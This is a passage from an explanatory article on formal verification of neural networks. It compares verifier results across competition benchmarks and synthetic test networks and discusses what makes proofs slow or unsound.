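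The transformers in the competition are deliberately small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel). One network divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The other uses 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which raises the number of attention scores per head in each layer from 16 to about 256. These networks have about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the TinyImageNet classifier, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided.

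Verifiers can sometimes prove properties that involve curved functions. One benchmark combines networks that predict how to run a power grid with formulas that check the predictions against physical limits. The formulas use sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions). α,β-CROWN, which can choose where to split the range of a curved function, proved 62 of the benchmark's 69 properties and found counterexamples to six, while SuperSimple proved 17.

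Functions with a jump cause a different problem. Three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition use neurons that output −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones. The linear bounds on these neurons can be off by almost 2 however narrow the input range is, whereas the gap of an unstable ReLU shrinks to zero as l or u approaches zero. The benchmark tests nine images at five radii from 1 to 15, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties. Most of the properties were false, since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. If the instances are in order of radius, eight of the nine unanswered ones use the smallest radius. For one image, α,β-CROWN gave no answer at the smallest radius and then found counterexamples in 246, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.8 seconds as the radius grew.

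### Varying one feature at a time

The competition's benchmarks come from different groups, so they weren't designed to separate the effects of width, depth and input size. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Dong Xu, David Shriver and colleagues, 2020) introduces GDVB, a benchmark generator designed to separate such effects. GDVB starts from one network and one property, and produces variants that differ in their inputs, their properties, and their numbers of neurons, convolutional layers and fully connected layers.

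Five features at five levels each give 3,125 combinations, which would take too long to test. GDVB selects a smaller set, with as few as 25 networks, in which every pair of levels from different features occurs at least once. Researchers can then compare networks that have similar numbers of neurons but different numbers of layers. GDVB has to retrain each variant to imitate the original, so the weights and margins change along with the architecture. ReluSplitter avoids this by keeping the function fixed, but it can't produce an ordinary network of another shape.

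One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses two-level lattice networks of different sizes. Each network has two inputs and one output, and computes minimums and maximums of linear functions. The number of linear functions rises from 8 to 64 in steps of 8, and the number of parameters rises from 17,000 to 67 million. For each network, the verifier must determine whether the output stays on one side of a randomly chosen number for all inputs between −2 and 2.

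The running times suggest that the 32 instances are listed in order of size. The effect of size depends heavily on the tool. From the start of the list to the end, α,β-CROWN's time per proof rose about sevenfold, from about 1 second to 7.5 seconds, while the number of parameters grew almost 4,000-fold. Vibecheck's time rose from 2 to 35 seconds, and Bright's from between 11 and 21 seconds to 160. NNV took 37 to 562 seconds to prove each of the first eight true properties and proved none of the other 12 within about ten minutes.

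The parameter count overstates the growth in this case. The benchmark's designer packed many separate computations into single large layers so that ordinary tools could read the networks, and most of the weights in those layers are zero.

### The largest networks with proofs

The table lists the four benchmarks with the largest networks among those where a tool proved at least one property. It also includes a controller with only 275 parameters for comparison. The proofs and counterexamples shown are those found by the best tool.

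| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | same class after a change to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 |
| Image generator (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | generated image shows a car at about the requested distance | 8 | 12 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | output stays on one side of a number | 20 | 12 |
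| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | error stays within limits, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 |
| Drone controller (lsnc) | 275 | 6 | controller keeps the drone stable | 68 | 12 |

The 138 million parameters of VGG-16 are constants, which a verifier only has to multiply and add. The image generators and lattice networks have at most five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input box into small pieces, as it does for ACAS Xu. Within a small enough piece, most neurons are stable even in a very large network.

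The drone controller also has few inputs, but its properties cover a wide region of positions and speeds rather than the neighborhood of a single point. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that α,β-CROWN without clipping needed 142 million subproblems for a benchmark of this kind. In the competition, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the drone controller's 68 true properties, taking less than half a minute for each. By comparison, four tools proved at least 15 of the VGG-16 properties.

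Malware classifiers show the opposite pattern. They have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, but SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 true properties without any splits.

Results on large networks also depend on whether the answer is a proof or a counterexample. The competition includes an aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, far more than VGG-16 has. Four tools solved all six of its instances, but every answer was a counterexample, which a tool can find by running the network.

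The number of parameters matters when the weights can vary, for instance when a device stores them with fewer digits. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extended NNV to this problem. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers, they let every weight in one layer change by up to 0.2% of the range of that layer's weights. Their method proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Each weight that can change adds an uncertain quantity, so verification takes much longer when the affected layers are wide or there are several of them.

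Exact analysis can take time that grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical method for networks that are too large for it. The method runs the network on sampled inputs and estimates a range that contains the outputs with a stated probability. Its running time depends on how long the network takes to process an input, whatever the architecture. It can therefore analyse large networks for medical images, but the result is not a proof, since the samples can miss a small region where the network fails. NNV's competition entry includes this method, so some properties counted as proved by NNV may have only a probabilistic guarantee.

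## Test networks with known answers: what else makes verification slow

When every tool in the competition times out on an instance, nobody knows whether the property is true. A proof that only one tool reports is also hard to check. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool had a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. Zhou and colleagues tested the same version of Marabou on the two transformers in SoundnessBench, and it reported proofs for 19 of 20 instances with planted counterexamples.

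SoundnessBench tests verifiers on properties known to be false. VeriStress-GT, by Troxell and colleagues, instead generates networks that are robust by construction. A short mathematical argument proves that each property is true, and the generator's settings can make the property harder to verify without changing the answer. ReluSplitter also keeps the answer fixed, but it starts from an existing instance and makes it harder only by adding unstable neurons.

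Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances from nine constructions, with a limit of ten minutes each. They used 32 CPU cores and no GPU, which probably put α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at a disadvantage.

### Five measures of difficulty

The study describes each instance by five numbers, none of which requires running a verifier:

- **Smallest sampled margin.** Compute the margin at many points in the input box and keep the lowest value. A small positive value suggests that a counterexample is close. The true minimum may be lower, because sampling can miss it.
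- **Interval gap.** Subtract the lower bound from interval arithmetic from the smallest sampled margin, then divide by the size of that margin. A gap of 10 means that interval arithmetic is too low by ten times the margin.
- **Unstable fraction.** Divide the number of neurons that interval bounds mark as unstable by the total number of neurons.
- **Distinct local behaviours.** Compute the gradient of the margin at each sampled point, round it to a grid and count the different results. The measure is the logarithm of this count.
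- **Input directions that matter.** If the margin's gradient at a point is (g₁, …, gₙ), compute (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²) and average over the sampled points. A gradient of (3, 0, 0) gives 1, (3, 1, 0) gives 1.6 and (1, 1, 1) gives 3. Where the margin is flat, the value is 0.

For the two-neuron network, with points spread evenly over the box, the measures are:

| ε | Smallest margin | Interval gap | Unstable fraction | Distinct gradients | Input directions |
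|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 100% | 2 | 0.13 |

The last column stays low because the margin changes only between x = −1 and x = 0, a small part of the box. In this network, the first three measures all get worse as the radius grows, but the constructions in VeriStress-GT can change some of them without changing others.

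### Pairs in which one neuron is always on

The first construction arranges neurons in pairs. Both neurons in a pair are unstable, but for every input, at least one of them is on.

A small version has two inputs, which differ from x₀ by d₁ and d₂, each between −1 and 1. The first pair is

a = max(0.1 + d₁, 0)

b = max(0.1 − d₁, 0)

Each pre-activation ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. The two pre-activations add up to 0.2, so the larger one is never below 0.1. The network takes the larger output as the pair's score, r₁. A second pair computes r₂ from d₂ in the same way. The margin is the smaller of the two scores, so it is at least 0.1 for every input.

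The network computes these maximums and minimums with more ReLUs:

r₁ = b + max(a − b, 0)

f = r₁ − max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

Interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, so it allows both to be zero. It puts each score between 0 and 2.2 and the margin as low as −2.2, which makes the interval gap 23.

Linear bounds do better because they keep d₁ as a variable. They give a + b ≥ 0.2, so r₁ ≥ 0.1, which is exact. The error comes from the last neuron, which computes max(r₁ − r₂, 0). Its pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.5 where the true value is 0, and the lower bound on the margin falls to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

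One split on that last neuron completes the proof, because f equals r₂ when the neuron is on and r₁ when it is off, and both are at least 0.1. The network has seven unstable neurons and up to 128 activation patterns, but a verifier that splits on the right neuron needs to solve only two subproblems. Splitting on a or b leaves the error in the last neuron. The largest networks in the test have 128 pairs, and 127 well-chosen splits would in principle be enough to verify them.

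| Verifier | Solved, of 14 | Average time, with timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 14 | 21 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 13 | 70 s |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 510 s |
| Marabou | 2 | 508 s |
| nnenum | 0 | – |

nnenum has no time listed because it could not process these networks, so its result of zero doesn't show how difficult they are. The other four tools' results ranged from 2 to 14 on the same networks, with the same unstable neurons.

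PyRAT's success may come from the way it represents sets of values. It uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1 (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). In the first pair, the pre-activations become 0.1 + e and 0.1 − e, where e is the same unknown, so their sum is exactly 0.2. But α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use bounds that preserve this relation, so preserving it can't be the whole explanation. Troxell and colleagues did not test what caused the differences. They recommend these networks for testing new branching rules, which fits the small example, where whether a split helps depends on which neuron is chosen.

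### A proof from the corners of the box

In the second construction, the correct class always scores 0, and every other class's score is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, minus a constant. Such a sum is convex, so its maximum over a box is at one of the corners. Computing the sum at every corner therefore gives the exact maximum, and setting the constant slightly above it keeps the class's score below 0. The number of corners doubles with each input that affects the scores, so this is practical only when few inputs affect them.

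The two-input network from Bunel and colleagues has this form. Its inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the property y > −5 is the same as a positive margin of

5 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)

At the four corners, the two ReLUs sum to 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the smallest margin is 1. Interval arithmetic assumes both ReLUs can equal 4 at once, so its lower bound on the margin is −3 and the interval gap is 4.

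Multiplying the weights of both ReLUs by 1,000 raises the largest sum to 4,000. With the constant at 4,001, the smallest margin is still 1, but the interval bound falls to −3,999 and the gap rises to 4,000. The number of unstable neurons stays at two. Troxell and colleagues enlarged the gap this way, varying the size of the weights from 0.0001 to a million and the number of ReLUs from 16 to 4,096.

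Triangles are exact in that example, but usually they are not. For max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the largest corner value is 2, while the upper lines of the triangles give an upper bound of 3. This error also grows with the weights, so a verifier has to remove nearly all of it to prove a small fixed margin.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved 19 of the 22 instances and Marabou solved 12. (nnenum could not process these networks either.) The tools slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew, although the measures of local behaviours and input directions were close to zero. Those two readings are surprisingly low, since the small example has two different gradients and depends on both inputs. Rounding the gradients to a coarse grid can hide such differences, so the networks may be less simple than the measures suggest.

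### Unstable neurons that hardly slow the proof

In other constructions, the size of a network or its share of unstable neurons can matter little. In one, the first layers use pairs of neurons that are always off for inputs in the box, so these layers produce the same output for every such input. Everything after them is constant, even if it has 50 layers. In another, each convolutional layer shrinks any change to its input by a fixed factor. With ten layers and a factor of 0.8, a change of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.002, too little to change the answer. Troxell and colleagues chose the constants in these shrinking networks aiming to make 10% to 70% of the neurons unstable.

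A third construction is a larger version of our two-neuron network. It uses pairs of convolutional neurons that share a weighted sum s and differ only in the constants they add, b and c. The difference max(s + b, 0) − max(s + c, 0) is never negative when b is greater than c. The network averages these differences over all pairs and positions, then adds a positive constant. The two-neuron network is the case with one pair, b = 1, c = 0 and an added constant of 0.5.

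The table gives the number of instances solved and the average time.

| Verifier | Constant, of 5 | Shrinking, of 50 | Convolutional pairs, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 5; 4 s | 50; 61 s | 36; 177 s |
| Marabou | 5; 6 s | 50; 8 s | 34; 168 s |
| NeuralSAT | 5; 5 s | 50; 232 s | 35; 236 s |
| PyRAT | 5; 4 s | 50; 4 s | 36; 134 s |
| nnenum | – | 50; 2 s | 31; 204 s |

Every tool proved all 50 properties of the shrinking networks, despite their unstable neurons. The argument in the mathematical proof also applies to interval arithmetic, because its ranges get narrower from layer to layer too. An unstable neuron adds little error when its range is narrow. The convolutional pairs are harder because relaxing the two neurons separately ignores that they share s.

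To look for general patterns, Troxell and colleagues combined these results with results from two existing benchmarks: 90 instances with fully connected digit classifiers, and the 30 instances of oval21. They grouped the instances by unstable fraction and by the number of input directions that matter. When few directions mattered, the unstable fraction had little effect on how often verifiers timed out.

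This is probably because a single split can then make many neurons stable at once, as halving one input's range can on the ACAS Xu networks. When the margin depends on hundreds of inputs, fixing one neuron or halving one input's range may leave most of the uncertainty.

The results on oval21 fit this explanation. Seven consecutive instances had more than 1,000 input directions that mattered, more than twice the highest value for any digit classifier. At most two of the five tools proved each of these instances. The last 16 digit-classifier instances stood out instead for their interval gaps, which were above 200,000, far larger than on the rest of the benchmark.

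These patterns depend on which instances the researchers chose. Nearly two-thirds come from artificial constructions, and a large group of easy instances, such as the shrinking networks, can lower the timeout rate for a range of unstable fractions. Training doesn't normally produce a network whose neurons are paired so neatly. The constructions prove that difficulty can come from several sources, but they can't show how often each source matters in practice.

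### A fraction is not a count

The number of unstable neurons may still matter, despite the finding about the unstable fraction. An unstable fraction of 10% means 10 unstable neurons in a network of 100 and 1,000 in a network of 10,000. *Clip-and-Verify* gives a worst case that doubles with each additional unstable neuron, however many stable ones the network has.

The fraction of neurons that are unstable can be a misleading guide to verification time. Tjeng and colleagues compared digit classifiers, including two convolutional networks with certified training. The larger of these two had a smaller unstable fraction (0.6% against 2.5%) but took 13 times as long to verify.

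Troxell and colleagues tried the raw count as a measure, along with the numbers of neurons, layers and parameters. They replaced the count with the fraction to correct for network size, but the worst-case formula depends on the count itself.

The fraction relies on interval bounds, so a tool with tighter bounds may also face far fewer unstable neurons than the fraction suggests. The interval gap has the same weakness. In the network of Bunel and colleagues, the gap is 4, but linear bounds prove the property without splitting.

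### Just inside the exact radius

Another construction makes verification hard by setting ε close to the network's exact robustness radius at a given input. It starts with a small network with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons. For each rival class, an integer program finds the smallest change to the input that makes the rival's score reach the correct class's score. The smallest of these changes is the exact robustness radius. The instance then sets ε to a fraction of that radius, from 0.5 to at least 0.9999.

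NeuralSAT solved 27 of the 31 instances and nnenum 24, while α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each solved 19. This nearly reverses the order on the paired neurons, where PyRAT and α,β-CROWN did best. PyRAT averaged 99 seconds, too little for it to have timed out on all 12 instances it missed, so it must have stopped early on most of them without an answer.

Trained networks also cause many timeouts near their robustness limits, but their true limits are often unknown. On these test networks, the verifier has to prove a property that would become false if the radius grew by 0.1% or even less.

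Polynomial networks show this effect more clearly because Troxell and colleagues varied one setting at a time. These networks have one hidden layer, which raises each neuron's value to a power instead of applying a ReLU. Each input x₀ lies 0.02 from a known point on the boundary between the two classes, and ε is 0.02 minus a small buffer. The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on five inputs per setting, with a five-minute limit for each input.

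| Changed setting | Proved, of 5 |
|---|---|
| None (100 neurons, power 10, buffer 0.005) | 5 |
| 500 neurons | 5 |
| Power 22 | 2 |
| Buffer 0.001 | 4 |
| Buffer 0.0001 | 1 |

Using five times as many neurons did not change the number of proofs, and the average time stayed below eight seconds. Cutting the buffer from 0.001 to 0.0001 increased ε by only 5%, from 0.019 to 0.0199, but reduced the number of proofs from four to one. Each setting had five inputs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. These instances are labeled robust because a numerical search from 50 random starting points found no other part of the boundary inside the box. Such a search can miss one, so these labels are less certain than the others.

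### False counterexamples and false proofs

All 225 properties are meant to be true, but Marabou reported counterexamples for five instances, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples to numerical tolerances, the small errors that programs allow when they compare numbers. Some occurred at 0.999 times the exact radius.

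Suppose the exact radius is 0.05, so ε is 0.04995. The nearest misclassified input lies 0.00005 outside the box. A tool that accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the box will report it as a counterexample, although the property is true.

Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed tolerances of this kind, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to lie exactly inside the box, but they still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, which can still cause trouble. If the margin near the edge of the box falls by 1 for each unit of distance, its smallest value in this example is 0.00005. This is within the output tolerance, so a tool that submitted an input with that margin as a counterexample would receive full points.

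The exact-radius labels have a similar limitation. Integer-programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits, so the computed radius may be slightly wrong. This error matters little for tests at half the radius but could matter at 0.9999 of it.

Tests at radii slightly above the exact one exposed a more dangerous error. A counterexample exists at these radii, but one verifier, which Troxell and colleagues do not name, sometimes reported a proof. It checked each rival class in turn with an integer program but returned only the last result. If the second of four rivals could outscore the correct class but the fourth could not, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The corrected version reports a counterexample as soon as it finds a rival that can outscore the correct class, and a proof only after ruling out every rival.

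Rounding errors alone can also produce false proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a trained network that a complete verifier had wrongly ruled out. PyRAT has a mode that guards against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The mode works only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time.

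Even if the verifier rounds carefully, its proof may not hold for the network in use, because the network's output can depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which can come out as 0 in standard double precision, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 correctly gives 1. When the proved margin is as small as 0.00001, the smallest used for the paired neurons, rounding differences may change the network's answer.
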